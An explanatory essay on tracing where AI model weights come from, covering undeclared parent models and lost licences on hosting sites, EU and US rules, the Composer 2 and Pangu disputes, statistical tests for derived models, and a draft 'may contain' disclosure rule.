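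Records that name the wrong parent model are harder to count than records that name none. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) points out that such errors can occur without bad intent, since an uploader can make a mistake or a third party can upload the model again. Bin Adil and Aamir recount a case that looks worse, in which the developers of Llama3-V faced evidence in June 2024 that they had substantially copied it from another model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5.

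*AI Supply Chain Galaxy* (Han, Shi and colleagues, 2026) found indirect signs of wrong or missing parents among 908,449 models with declared relatives. Uploaders claimed the licence of Meta's Llama 3 for 8,924 models, and that of Llama 2 for 3,883, without the official ancestry to support it. For these models, which make up 1.4 percent of the sample, either the licence or the family history is probably wrong or incomplete. This check would miss a false parent with a plausible licence.

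Licences are easier to compare, and uploaders often lose or change them. Han and colleagues compared parents and children for each kind of derivation:

| Derivation | Parents without a licence | Children without a licence | Restrictive licence replaced by a permissive one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter | 4.49% | 56.67% | 1.59% |
| Fine-tuning | 10.22% | 25.92% | 8.05% |
| Merging | 35.86% | 62.50% | 3.03% |
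| Quantisation | 21.96% | 29.73% | 4.06% |

Han and colleagues suggest that developers who have spent money and private data on fine-tuning come to see the result as their own. This is a reasonable guess. The low figure for adapters in the last column is less reassuring than it looks, because more than half of the adapters have no licence. The study's rules also give only a rough indication of legal problems.

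Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, compared 320,065 pairs of parent models and the child models derived from them, and found different licences in 14.98 percent. A different licence is not always an error, but the direction of the changes is suspicious. Google's Gemma licence requires anyone who passes on a derived model to include a copy of its terms. When uploaders replaced that licence, they most often chose Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which requires including Gemma's terms. A child's model card, the document that explains what a model is for and how it performs, was also about half as long as its parent's.

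A user who wants the full history may have to follow several generations of these records. The page for one merged model, NeuralLLaMa-3-8b-DT-v0.1, lists three parents, but Han and colleagues traced 19 ancestors. At least two of those ancestors had licences that forbid commercial use.

Bills of materials have the same gaps. Erfan and colleagues generated 97,940 of them for models with more than 100 downloads. The bills' completeness scores averaged 54.31 out of 100, and none exceeded 68.7. About 73 percent listed a licence and 39 percent a dataset, but only 211 bills had a substantive description. Even the completeness scores are generous, because they count any field that has been filled in, whether or not the entry is true.

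More information disappears when a developer builds a model into an application. Jewitt and colleagues examined 2,104 links between applications and models that had complete licence documents. The application kept the model's copyright notice in only 121 cases, or 5.75 percent. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) followed chains from dataset to model to application and found that 37.5 percent lost at least one category of licence.

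### Legal duties in late 2026

The European Union's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Article 53 requires the provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers who release their weights under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model poses a "systemic risk".

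Someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. The European Commission's *General FAQ* calls this an exceptional case. If the modifier doesn't know the original compute figure and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk, as the law firm Freshfields explains.

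Ordinary fine-tuning falls far below this threshold. By the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, training a model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, takes 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The threshold is a third of that, or 2.1 × 10²⁴. Fine-tuning all the weights on 100 million tokens takes 4.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, which is 1/50,000 of the threshold.

The training-compute test sensibly spares small developers, but it is a poor guide to where weights came from. Merging and quantising need almost no training compute, so someone can publish a model made entirely from other people's weights without taking on a provider's duties under the Act. The parent model's licence may still require them to credit its developer.

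In the United States, mandatory disclosure of a model's origin was still a proposal in November 2026. The Treasury and the White House science office had discussed requiring companies to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters story. The aim was to discourage the use of Chinese models without banning it. It was unclear whether a formal rule would follow. Anyone drafting such a rule would have to decide whether a Chinese model still counts as Chinese after an American company has trained it further.

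In April 2024, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, told operators of public generative AI apps to display the name and filing number of the registered model they use. Users can learn from this which registered model an app uses, but not whether the model's developer started from someone else's weights.

### Composer 2 and its late-declared base

The American company Anysphere launched Composer 2, a model for its coding tool Cursor, in March 2026. The company reported that the model scored 61.3 on its internal benchmark, up from 44.2 for the previous version, according to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026). The launch post did not mention Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

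Users then noticed references to Kimi in the model name used by Cursor's software. One asked the company to confirm or deny that Composer 2 was a fine-tuned Kimi K2.5, in a Cursor forum thread titled *Share your experience with Composer 2!* Within days, Cursor confirmed that Kimi K2.5 was the base model. Aman Sanger, a co-founder, called it "a miss" not to have mentioned this from the start.

eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice-president, put Kimi's share of the total training compute at roughly 25 percent. Cursor's own training accounted for the rest. The figure supports Cursor's view that it did most of the work, but it does not excuse the omission, because Cursor still started from Moonshot's weights.

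The amount of compute Cursor used also matters under the EU's test. If Cursor used three times as much as Moonshot had, its compute was nine times the one-third threshold. Cursor would then have a provider's duties in the EU, assuming that it offers Composer 2 there and that a coding model counts as general-purpose. The calculation depends on Robinson's figure of a quarter, which The Decoder describes as a share of the pretraining, not of all the compute.

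Moonshot's licence had its own naming rule. The forum user quoted a clause that requires commercial products with more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue to display the Kimi name prominently. Whether Cursor broke the clause depends on its revenue and on any separate agreement with Moonshot, so the late declaration alone does not prove a breach.

Hashes and signatures would not have helped Cursor's customers. Cursor offers Composer 2 through its own product and keeps the weights on its servers, so customers had no file to check. They learned the name of the base model because somebody had left it where they could see it.

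On 29 April, the House Homeland Security Committee and China Select Committee (2026) wrote to Anysphere's chief executive about the use of Chinese models in software tools. In their report that November, the committees' chairmen warned that a model can be "downloaded once, adapted, renamed, and passed into other products" without disclosure of its origin. The chairmen oppose reliance on Chinese technology and chose their examples to support that position, but the description fits Composer 2 at its launch. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), which reviewed parts of the report, found no allegation that Anysphere had broken a law.

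Cursor has since published its training recipe for Composer 2, including the starting model, Kimi K2.5, and it followed the same recipe for Composer 2.5. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, Cursor has not disclosed the data it used for the additional training.

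## Testing whether one AI model was copied from another

Users traced Composer 2 to Kimi K2.5 through a leftover model name. Without such a clue, an outsider can use a provenance test to look for evidence in the model itself, regardless of its documentation. Some tests check for a mark that the developer added before release. Others measure similarities that a copy inherits from its parent without anyone intending it.

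### Planted marks and inherited traces

A watermark is a signal that a developer deliberately puts into a model's weights or behaviour. In a simple case, the developer trains the model before release to complete a secret, random string of characters in a particular way. If somebody else's model later completes the string in the same way, it very probably descends from the marked one, because an unrelated model would not have been trained on that completion.

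The developer can check for this kind of mark by sending the suspect model a message, without seeing its weights. But the developer must add the mark before release, so it can't help with the millions of unmarked models already in circulation. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) adds that planting marks requires costly retraining and may make the model worse.

"Watermark" can also mean a pattern in a model's output. The software that picks each word slightly favours some words over others, and a detector recognises the resulting pattern. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) point out in *Independence Tests for Language Models* that this method doesn't suit published weights, because it works only while the developer controls how the model generates text.

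A fingerprint, by contrast, is a distinctive trait that ordinary training leaves in a model. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) uses the two words this way, although some researchers also call planted secrets fingerprints. Unusual training data can leave a very clear trace. *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (Zhang and Goldstein, 2025) reports that investigators in the dispute over Llama3-V and MiniCPM asked about rare oracle bone inscriptions, an ancient form of Chinese writing. The expected answers were the corresponding modern Chinese characters, which an unrelated model was unlikely to know.

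| Evidence | Access to the suspect model | Preparation before release |
|---|---|---|
| Secret question and answer | Answers only | Yes |
| Mark in the weights | Weights | Yes |
| Similar weights | Weights | No |
| Similar activations (the numbers a model computes internally as it reads a text) | Weights, and a computer that can run the model | No |
| Similar outputs | Answers only | No |

Alder, the imaginary company whose model Priya fine-tuned, could use any of these methods on ContractHelper if it had planted a mark in advance. Moonshot could have tested Composer 2 only with the methods that rely on a model's answers, because Composer 2's weights are not public.

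### A test that compares weights

Developers set a new model's weights to random numbers before training it. Zhu and colleagues call two models independent if their weights were randomized separately, even if both models were then trained on the same data. A fine-tuned model is not independent of its parent, because it started from the parent's trained weights. The test assumes that two models are independent and measures how poorly their weights fit that assumption.

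The method relies on the order of the hidden units. Each layer of a language model has thousands of these units, and each one combines the layer's inputs into a single number. Reordering them doesn't change the model's answers, as long as each unit keeps its own connections. The order is arbitrary and comes from the random weights the model had before training. Ordinary training treats all the units alike, so shuffling them before training would have produced the same model with its units in the shuffled order.

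If two models were trained from separate starting weights, there is no reason to expect the fifth unit in one to correspond to the fifth unit in the other. A fine-tuned copy normally keeps its parent's unit order, because fine-tuning changes the units' weights without rearranging the units.

In the simplest version of the test, a computer does the following:

1. It measures the distance between the weights of model A and model B.
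2. It makes 99 copies of model A, shuffles the units in each copy at random, and measures the distance from each copy to model B.
3. It ranks the real model A among the 100 versions by closeness to model B.

If the models are independent, the real order is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100, so it has a 1 in 100 chance of coming first. That figure is the p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the models are independent. Zhu and colleagues compared Llama 2 with four models derived from it, and each comparison gave a p-value of 0.01, the lowest possible with 99 copies. Four independent models gave values between 0.26 and 0.98.

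A p-value of one in a million would take about a million shuffled copies. Zhu and colleagues therefore also use a faster method. A program pairs each unit in model A with a similar unit in model B, using every unit once and making the total similarity as high as possible. It then checks whether the paired units occupy the same positions, using Spearman's rank correlation:

*r* = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*h*(*h*² − 1)),

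where *h* is the number of units and *d* is the difference in position within each pair. For a tiny layer with five units, the results might look like this:

| Positions in B of the units paired with A's units 1 to 5 | Σ*d*² | *r* |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 2, 3, 5, 4 | 2 | 0.9 |
| 3, 5, 1, 4, 2 | 26 | −0.3 |

Five units would line up perfectly by chance once in 120 attempts. Real layers have many more units, so they offer far stronger evidence. In Meta's Llama 3.1-8B, each such layer has 14,336 units, and even a correlation of 0.1 would have a p-value below 10⁻³². The program then combines the p-values from all the layers into one.

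Zhu and colleagues tried this test on 21 public models with the same structure as the 7-billion-weight version of Llama. Public documentation showed that 69 of the 210 possible pairs were related, and the test identified all 69. One of the related models was Llemma, which descends from Llama 2 but had 750 billion tokens of additional training, more than a third of Llama 2's original amount. The test also linked Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, to Llama 2-70B, with a p-value below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, too small for the software to represent. For Llama 3.1-70B, an unrelated model of the same size, the p-value was 0.57.

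Zhu and colleagues tested whether training two models in the same way on the same text could make them falsely appear related. They trained two models that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their data. At four points during training, the faster weight test gave p-values between 0.64 and 0.82, so there was no false alarm. However, the training stopped at 18 billion tokens, less than 1 percent of what Llama 2 received.

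The exact p-values also depend on ordinary training and on both models having the same structure. For other cases, Zhu and colleagues developed a second test, whose score behaves like a p-value in experiments but has no mathematical guarantee. It can compare individual layers, and it identified the parts of Llama 3.1-8B that Meta had probably reused in the smaller Llama 3.2-3B. Meta had already announced that the smaller model came from the larger one.

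Neither version of the test shows which model was copied from the other. A match could mean that model A descends from model B, that B descends from A, or that both descend from a third model. Release dates or training records are needed to determine which.

### A test that needs only answers

If the weights are secret, the tester has to compare what the models write, but simple similarity can mislead. Zhu and colleagues found that Llama 2's next-token predictions were closer to those of Amber, an unrelated model, than to those of CodeLlama, which descends from Llama 2.

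*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) tests whether a suspect model was derived from a suspected parent by comparing the suspect with both the parent and a set of control models. The controls are similar in purpose to the parent but unrelated to the suspect. The tester sends every model the same short random prompts and records the next token from each. The prompts must not have an obvious continuation, since almost any model would complete "To be or not to" with "be". The tester names a parent only if the suspect agrees with it significantly more often than with every control model, after correcting for multiple comparisons.

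For example, suppose a suspect model gives the same token as its suspected parent on 1,500 of 3,000 prompts (50 percent), and the same token as the closest control on 1,200 (40 percent). The standard error of the difference is about 1.3 percentage points, so the gap is nearly eight standard errors and chance is a very poor explanation. If the rates were 41 and 40 percent, a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in five, and the tester could not name a parent.

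Nikolić and colleagues tested the method on more than 600 models from Hugging Face. With 3,000 prompts, 90 to 95 percent of the parents it named were correct (its precision). It found the parent of 80 to 90 percent of the derived models (its recall).

On the larger of the two test sets, going from 500 prompts to 2,000 raised recall from 56 to 77 percent but lowered precision from 95 to 92 percent. With more data, the test picks up smaller similarities, and some of these have causes other than copying. For example, two medical models may often agree because they learned from similar textbooks. A low p-value in this test makes chance an unlikely explanation for the similarity, but the cause could still be shared training data.

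The choice of controls matters even more. When Nikolić and colleagues used only four randomly chosen controls, precision fell to 55 percent on one test set and below 10 percent on the other, which contained many specialised models. If the controls are all general chatbots, two unrelated coding models will look similar enough to suggest copying.

### Stronger tests in 2026

*Stemma*, from the University of Oxford, replaces random prompts with 40 multiple-choice questions. Zhang and colleagues choose questions that the source model gets wrong consistently and with confidence, and that an unrelated model rarely gets wrong in the same way. Teachers look for shared mistakes in exams for the same reason: they are stronger evidence of copying than shared correct answers.

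In one example, the source was Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B. A version of it trained to follow instructions gave the same answer as the source to 39 of the 40 questions, while Qwen3-1.7B, which Zhang and colleagues count as unrelated, did so for 10. With 40 random questions, the instruction-trained version matched the source on 32 and Qwen3-1.7B on 21.

The table shows how several methods performed. The false-alarm rate is the share of unrelated pairs that a test wrongly flags. MDIR, Zhang and Goldstein's method, aligns the two models' embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent tokens) and calculates how likely such a good fit would be by chance.

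| Method | Access | Test set | Related pairs found | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDIR | Weights | LeaFBench | 100% | 1% |
| Spread of attention weights | Weights | LeaFBench | 99.2% | 1% |
| modelDNA | Weights | LineageBench | 13 of 13 | 0 of 107 |
| *Stemma* | Answers | 770 pairs | 87.8% | 1% |
| Nikolić and colleagues' method, as *Stemma* retested it | Answers | 770 pairs | 19.4% | 1% |

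The last row looks much worse than the original results, mainly because the prompts were formatted differently. Many chat models are meant to receive each message inside a template, a fixed wrapper of text. In the retest, the suspect models received the template but some source models received bare prompts. When all the models received bare prompts, Nikolić and colleagues' method ranked related pairs above unrelated ones 98.8 percent of the time, slightly more often than *Stemma*, though *Stemma* still found more related pairs at the 1 percent false-alarm rate. An outsider who tests a commercial chatbot usually can't choose the template, so the less favourable result is relevant in practice.

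Access to weights clearly helps, but the test sets are small. Bin Adil and Aamir report no false alarms in 107 comparisons for their public scanning tool, modelDNA. A tool with a true false-alarm rate of 2.8 percent would still produce none in 107 comparisons about one time in 20. They acknowledge the limited scale, and they treat a false accusation as the worst error. If the tool estimates a 50 to 90 percent probability that two models are related, it reports the evidence as suggestive and names no parent.

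modelDNA can also estimate the recipe of a merged model if the user supplies a list of possible parents. For Monarch-7B, whose published proportions are 36, 34 and 30 percent, it calculated 37.1, 34.7 and 29.1. An undeclared parent could therefore reappear in the record, but only if somebody thought to put it on the list.

Researchers have begun to extend output tests beyond language models. *Fingerprints Run in the Family* (2026) describes a test for image generators that uses sets of eight pictures. On 29 previously unseen generators, its AUROC was 0.89 (0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect).

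### Copies that leave little trace

Long retraining weakens the similarities that these tests measure, and a determined copier may disguise a model. Both *Stemma* and the method of Nikolić and colleagues assume that nobody has adapted the suspect model to avoid the test. A negative result is therefore weaker evidence than a positive one.

Distillation passes on a model's behaviour but not its weights. Zhu and colleagues count a distilled model as independent of its source, but *Stemma*, by Zhang and colleagues, counts it as related. Both definitions are reasonable, but a licence or law that required disclosure of "copied" models would need to specify one. If it covered distillation, it could not be enforced with a weight test.

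An output test might detect distillation, but it can also wrongly link models that merely behave alike. Zhang and Goldstein cite evidence that models of different origin give nearly identical answers to many open-ended questions. The DNA test for a modified crop doesn't have quite this problem, because it looks for a junction specific to one event. Similarity between models is a matter of degree, so somebody has to decide how similar two models must be before one is treated as a copy of the other.

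### Screening 100,000 models

Suppose a hosting site screens 100,000 models for undeclared copies of one company's model, and 50 of them are copies. At *Stemma*'s published rates, the site's test would find 87.8 percent of the copies and wrongly flag 1 percent of the unrelated models.

- Copies found: 50 × 0.878 ≈ 44.
- Unrelated models flagged: 99,950 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000.

The site would flag about 1,044 models as copies, and 96 percent of those flags would be wrong. This happens even though the test is fairly accurate, because unrelated models outnumber copies by almost 2,000 to one. Checking each model against ten possible parents could produce several thousand more false alarms.

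A lower false-alarm rate would help a great deal, if the test could still find 44 copies:

| False-alarm rate | Correct accusations | Wrong accusations | Share that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 44 | 1,000 | 96% |
| 0.1% | 44 | 100 | 69% |
| 0.01% | 44 | 10 | 19% |

It is hard to show that a test has reached the bottom row. Researchers would need to test about 30,000 unrelated pairs with no false alarms to be 95 percent confident that the false alarm rate was no higher than 0.01 percent. *Stemma*'s main test set had 672 unrelated pairs, so its 1 percent false alarm rate amounts to only six or seven pairs.

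Zhu and colleagues' exact p-values avoid much of this difficulty, because the false-alarm rate follows from the mathematics. If the site flagged only p-values below one in a billion, it could expect practically no false alarms among 100,000 independent models that met the test's assumptions. The site could sensibly screen models by their answers, then compare the weights of the 1,044 flagged models wherever those weights are public.

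The same test is much more reliable when there is already good reason for suspicion. If half of the suspects are copies, about 99 percent of the accusations will be correct. Nikolić and colleagues' precision of 90 to 95 percent would not hold across a whole website, because 383 of the 531 models in their larger test set were derived from others. Zhang and colleagues advise against basing an accusation on a *Stemma* score alone, and recommend considering it alongside licences, development records and other technical evidence.

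### The dispute over Pangu and Qwen

In mid-2025, the Chinese technology company Huawei published the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a "mixture of experts" model that uses only some of its 72 billion weights for each token. On 4 July, a group called HonestAGI posted *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025), which accused Huawei of "upcycling" Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, or reusing the smaller model's weights as the starting point for a mixture of experts.

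The test uses the attention weights, which help a model relate the words in a text to each other. It calculates the standard deviation of these weights, a measure of how widely the values spread, for each layer. This gives a curve from the first layer to the last that can be compared with other models' curves. For the four types of attention weights, the correlations between Pangu's and Qwen's curves were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, an average of 0.927. Most other pairs among the twelve models compared scored between 0.3 and 0.7.

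Yoon and colleagues also checked models with a known history. Alibaba had openly upcycled one of its own models, and the curves of the original and upcycled models remained similar. Critics also had evidence from Huawei's code, which contained the notice "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group", according to zhangxinyue (2025) on the news site TMTPost. A former employee claimed that Pangu reused elements of Qwen, according to a press report listed in the Emerging Technology Observatory's digest *China's AI Action Plan* (2025).

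Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation on 5 July, saying the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" (The Star, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*, 2025). It also said the model was the first large model built entirely on Huawei's own Ascend chips. The lab acknowledged using open-source code from other language models, but said it had followed the licences and marked the copyright (Yicai Global, *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*). HonestAGI's analysis later disappeared from GitHub, although an archived copy survived (The Decoder, *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims*).

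The copyright notice is weak evidence of copied weights, because Huawei's explanation accounts for it. A company can borrow the code that runs a model and still train its own weights. The statement about Ascend chips doesn't rule out copying, since Huawei could have used those chips to continue training somebody else's model.

The correlation is harder to dismiss, because the same kind of measurement found 99.2 percent of related pairs on LeaFBench with a 1 percent false-alarm rate. But in *Who Built This Model?*, Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) compared more than 110 pairs and found that it often gave high scores to independently trained models too. It can still separate the two groups if related models score even higher, but the result then depends on the cutoff the tester chooses. That choice is difficult, because correlations within the Qwen family ranged from 0.4 to 0.9 in Yoon and colleagues'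 own results. Each curve also has only a few dozen points, and two curves that rise or fall smoothly can be highly correlated without any copying.

The figure of 0.927 therefore justified a closer investigation but did not prove that Huawei had copied the weights. Yoon and colleagues went well beyond their evidence when they wrote that the model's main contributors were "probably aware of their misconduct". Bin Adil and Aamir's tool uses more defensible wording for a match, describing the weights as "statistically consistent with derivation from" another model.

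Huawei could answer the question better with an early checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved near the start of training) and records that establish its date. If the company trained Pangu from scratch, that checkpoint should show no sign of Qwen's weights. In the February 2026 version of their paper, Zhang and Goldstein still listed Pangu Pro MoE under "unclear origin".

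## Would a "may contain" rule work for AI weights?

Huawei had no duty to publish an early checkpoint of Pangu, and outsiders could not settle where the model's weights came from without that checkpoint. A rule modelled on the Curitiba decision would require whoever passed on a model's weights to state which other models those weights came from. Such a rule could work fairly well for models that people share openly on hosting sites, but it would do little about leaked weights or copies that somebody wants to hide.

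A search found nobody who had applied the Cartagena Protocol's rules on shipping papers to model weights, so the comparison here relies on a draft rule and three invented cases. Writers on AI governance usually draw on other precedents. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) lists civil aviation, the UN's climate panel, the physics laboratory CERN and arms control among the models for new international institutions, and *Biosafety Regulations BMBL and their relevance for AI* borrows from laboratory safety rules. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) does cite the protocol, but in an argument about the precautionary principle. ETC Group, which campaigns on new technologies, asks whether organisms designed with AI undermine the protocol.

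### A draft rule

> Anyone who publishes a model's weights, or gives them to another organisation, must attach a signed statement with a contact for questions. If the sender trained the model from random starting weights, the statement must say so. If the sender started from other models, the statement must say that the model **contains** weights from them and give the name and hash of each. If the sender does not know the ancestry of one of those models, the statement must also say that the model **may contain** weights from others, and list likely candidates and any checks the sender made. A hosting site may not publish weights without a statement.

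"Contains" covers weights that someone has fine-tuned, merged, quantised or pruned, but not distilled models, because distillation copies no weights. Clause 1 has no equivalent in the grain rules, which require no papers for a conventional cargo. Without clause 1, users could not tell an original model from one whose uploader had not listed its parent models.

The draft assumes that somebody sends the weights and can be made to sign a statement, that the sender knows the parent models or can identify them, that somebody else can check the statement, and that a vague statement is better than none.

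### Making the sender sign

A grain cargo has an exporter and an importer, both named on an invoice. American export rules, too, are "designed for discrete transfers of static information between known parties", in the words of Just Security, a website on national security law. Someone who posts weights online has no particular recipient in mind and may use an invented name. Hugging Face, ModelScope and PyTorch Hub all let any user upload models freely, according to *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (2026).

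This is why the draft also puts a duty on the hosting site, which can refuse a file that lacks a statement even if it doesn't know who the uploader is. This would be a small technical step, since Hugging Face already scans every upload for malware, unsafe code and exposed passwords, and gives organisations badges that confirm their identity. But an uploader could sign with a false name or move to a site that doesn't require a statement, so most of the accurate statements would come from people with a reputation to protect.

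There is also a constitutional objection in the United States. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but wants any licensing system to include First Amendment protections. The draft is less restrictive than a licensing system because nobody has to wait for permission to publish. But American courts also limit what the government can force people to say, so requiring a short list of parent models would be easier to defend than requiring developers to write at length about a model's risks.

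### Finding the parents

Fewer than a third of the Hugging Face records that Jewitt and colleagues collected listed a base model. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites a study of 159,000 models on the site, of which 14 percent disclosed their training datasets and 32 percent specified a licence. These gaps don't necessarily count against the draft, because an uploader may leave a field empty despite having the information. A developer has to load the parent files to fine-tune or merge models, and so knows which files they were, whereas a grain elevator operator no longer knows which grain came from which truck once the trucks have emptied.

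Gaps further back in a model's ancestry are harder to fill. Suppose Priya had built ContractHelper on a model from a stranger who declared nothing. She could run a provenance test, but *When Models Meet Users* also reports research in which sibling models were often more alike than parent and child, so the closest match might be a sibling of the stranger's model rather than its parent. The draft therefore asks her only to identify the file she used and to say that its ancestry is unknown. If somebody later discovers where that file came from, they can use its hash to find every statement that lists it. An importer can't improve a vague grain invoice this way after the ship has unloaded.

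Hosting sites could do most of this work. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes, as future work, signed model cards and software interfaces that carry parentage through fine-tuning and redistribution. With such a tool, a site could copy the parent models' statements into the new model's record, and the uploader would only have to correct mistakes.

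### Checking the statement

No customs officer will inspect the file, and few users could run a provenance test. Searching a whole hosting site by comparing models' answers would produce mostly false accusations.

A "may contain" statement makes checking easier because it names a parent model to test for. Anyone can check an exact copy by comparing its hash with the parent's. For a fine-tuned model, the hosting site can compare its weights with those of the named parent instead of searching thousands of possible parents. Similarly, a list of events narrows what a grain laboratory has to test for.

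An omitted parent model is much harder to catch than a falsely declared one. If Omar merges four models and declares three, tests for those three will all come back positive, and nobody will find the fourth without a reason to suspect it.

### What a vague statement is worth

People who upload models would have the same reason as grain exporters to put "may contain" on everything. If every model on Hugging Face carried the phrase, a developer who had kept careful records would get no credit for it.

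The Parties tried to prevent this in Curitiba by requiring a list of events beside the phrase. The draft goes further, because senders must always identify the files they used and can apply "may contain" only to the ancestors of those files. A cautious uploader could still list fifty famous models as candidates, but averaging works only between models of the same structure, so listing dozens of models of other sizes as candidates for a merged model would look careless at best.

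The phrase would be most useful after something had gone wrong. Suppose researchers find a hidden flaw in Alder's model, and uploaders have declared that 400 other models contain its weights and listed it as a possible source for 150 more. A security team would start with the 400 and test the 150 for a relationship to Alder's model, but it would still miss any descendant whose uploader had lied.

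### Three models and their statements

**An exact copy.** A site called Birch Mirror downloads Alder's model, Alder-1, and uploads it again under another name.

> This model **contains** the weights of Alder-1, unchanged.
>
> Original publisher: Alder (signature attached).
>
> Hash of the weights file: (64 characters), as on Alder's signed list.
>
> Contact: Birch Mirror (email address).

"May contain" would be wrong here, because Birch Mirror can be certain.

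Omar merges five models he found online by averaging their weights. Three are documented descendants of Alder-1. The pages for the other two, LexBlend and CourtNotes, list no parent models.

> This model **contains** weights from ContractHelper (30%), TaxPilot (25%), ClauseFinder (20%), LexBlend (15%) and CourtNotes (10%). The hashes of all five files are attached. ContractHelper, TaxPilot and ClauseFinder derive from Alder-1. The ancestry of LexBlend and CourtNotes is unknown, so this model **may contain** weights from other models through them. The candidates with the same structure are Alder-1 and Rowan-2. We read both model pages but did not run a provenance test. The contact is Omar (email address).

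The statement is right to use "contains" for the five files Omar knows he used and "may contain" for whatever LexBlend and CourtNotes were made from. A wrong hash for any of the five files would show that he was careless or dishonest. A user with more time or money than Omar can also see from the second-to-last line that a weight test is still worth running.

**A model with no identifiable sender.** A fraud investigator finds a model running on a rented server. The customer gave a false name, and the files include no licence or model card. Nobody is available to make a statement, so the only honest entry under the draft is silence. The investigator can write something else:

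> These weights were found on a rented server without a statement, and the sender is unknown. Their hash matches no published file. A weight comparison found that they are statistically related to Alder-1 but did not establish the direction of copying. They were examined by (laboratory and contact).

This is a laboratory result, so it should not be labelled "contains" or "may contain", which record what a sender found out or failed to find out. It would be equally wrong to infer from a missing statement that the model was not derived from another model. A Mexican buyer could draw a conclusion from a missing "may contain" because the North American arrangement specified when a known exporter should leave the phrase out.

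| Situation | Wording | What would show it to be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | "Contains" | A different hash |
| Fine-tuned model with a known parent | "Contains" | A weight test that finds no relationship |
| Merge with unknown ancestors | "Contains" for the files used, "may contain" for their ancestors | For "contains", a false or missing parent; for "may contain", almost nothing |
| Model trained from random weights | "No parents" | A match with an older model |
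| No identifiable sender | Silence | Nothing, because nobody has claimed anything |

### Where files differ from grain

A rule for AI weights has much less need to allow for unintended presence than a rule for grain. Grain gets mixed at the first elevator and can't be identified afterwards, but an exact copy of a file keeps the same hash however many times it is copied. Merging models is also deliberate, because someone has to load both sets of weights. A developer can still use a mislabelled file in good faith, however.

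The rule would be harder to enforce for weights than for shipments of organisms. A ship has to dock somewhere, and officials can hold it there until the papers arrive. The nearest thing to a port for weights is a hosting site, but people can avoid inspection there by copying the files directly from one laptop to another.

A single violation can also matter more for model weights than for grain. If 1 percent of grain exporters ignore the rules, roughly 1 percent of the grain arrives without proper papers, but one person who strips the statement from a model and posts the weights can give everybody an unlabelled copy. Suppose 200 organisations hold a model, and each independently has a 1 percent chance of letting such a copy out. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 percent.

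A threshold such as the European Union's 0.9 percent also has no obvious counterpart for weights. In a cargo with 0.5 percent modified maize, 995 of every thousand kernels are unmodified, but a merge that takes 0.5 percent from one parent changes every weight on which the models differ. If a weight is 0.40 in that parent and 0.20 in the other, it becomes 0.201. The size of the effect depends on how far apart the parents were as well as on the percentage. Once someone fine-tunes the merged model, the percentage still records how the merge was made but no longer measures that parent's share of the model. The draft therefore has no threshold. Omar already knows all five parents, so listing the smallest means writing one more line.

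### The American control on closed weights

An American export rule used computation to measure how much a model had changed. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, required a licence to export the weights of the largest closed models, meaning unpublished models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. The bureau would normally refuse a licence for destinations outside a group of 18 close partners. It reasoned that weights are easy to copy and that a single diversion would be hard to contain.

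Published weights were exempt. So was a model made by training published weights further, as long as the extra training used no more than 2 × 10²⁵ operations or a quarter of the computation needed to match the best published model, whichever was higher. The second limit would apply once that computation passed 8 × 10²⁵ operations. This exemption is the closest equivalent to a grain threshold, but it depends on the amount of extra training and not on where the weights came from, so Omar could merge any number of published models without using up the allowance.

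The rule had a limited equivalent of shipping papers. Exporters who used one of its licence exceptions had to notify the recipient in writing with each shipment, citing the exception and specifying the items, but they did not have to name parent models.

*The Open Weight Paradox* calls the control largely symbolic because of its exemptions. That criticism is fair if the aim is to track copies, since people mostly copy and alter published models, which were exempt. It is less fair given that the bureau wanted to keep unpublished weights away from hostile governments and thieves. But the control would have covered fewer models after every strong open release, because the bureau also exempted closed models less capable than the best published one.

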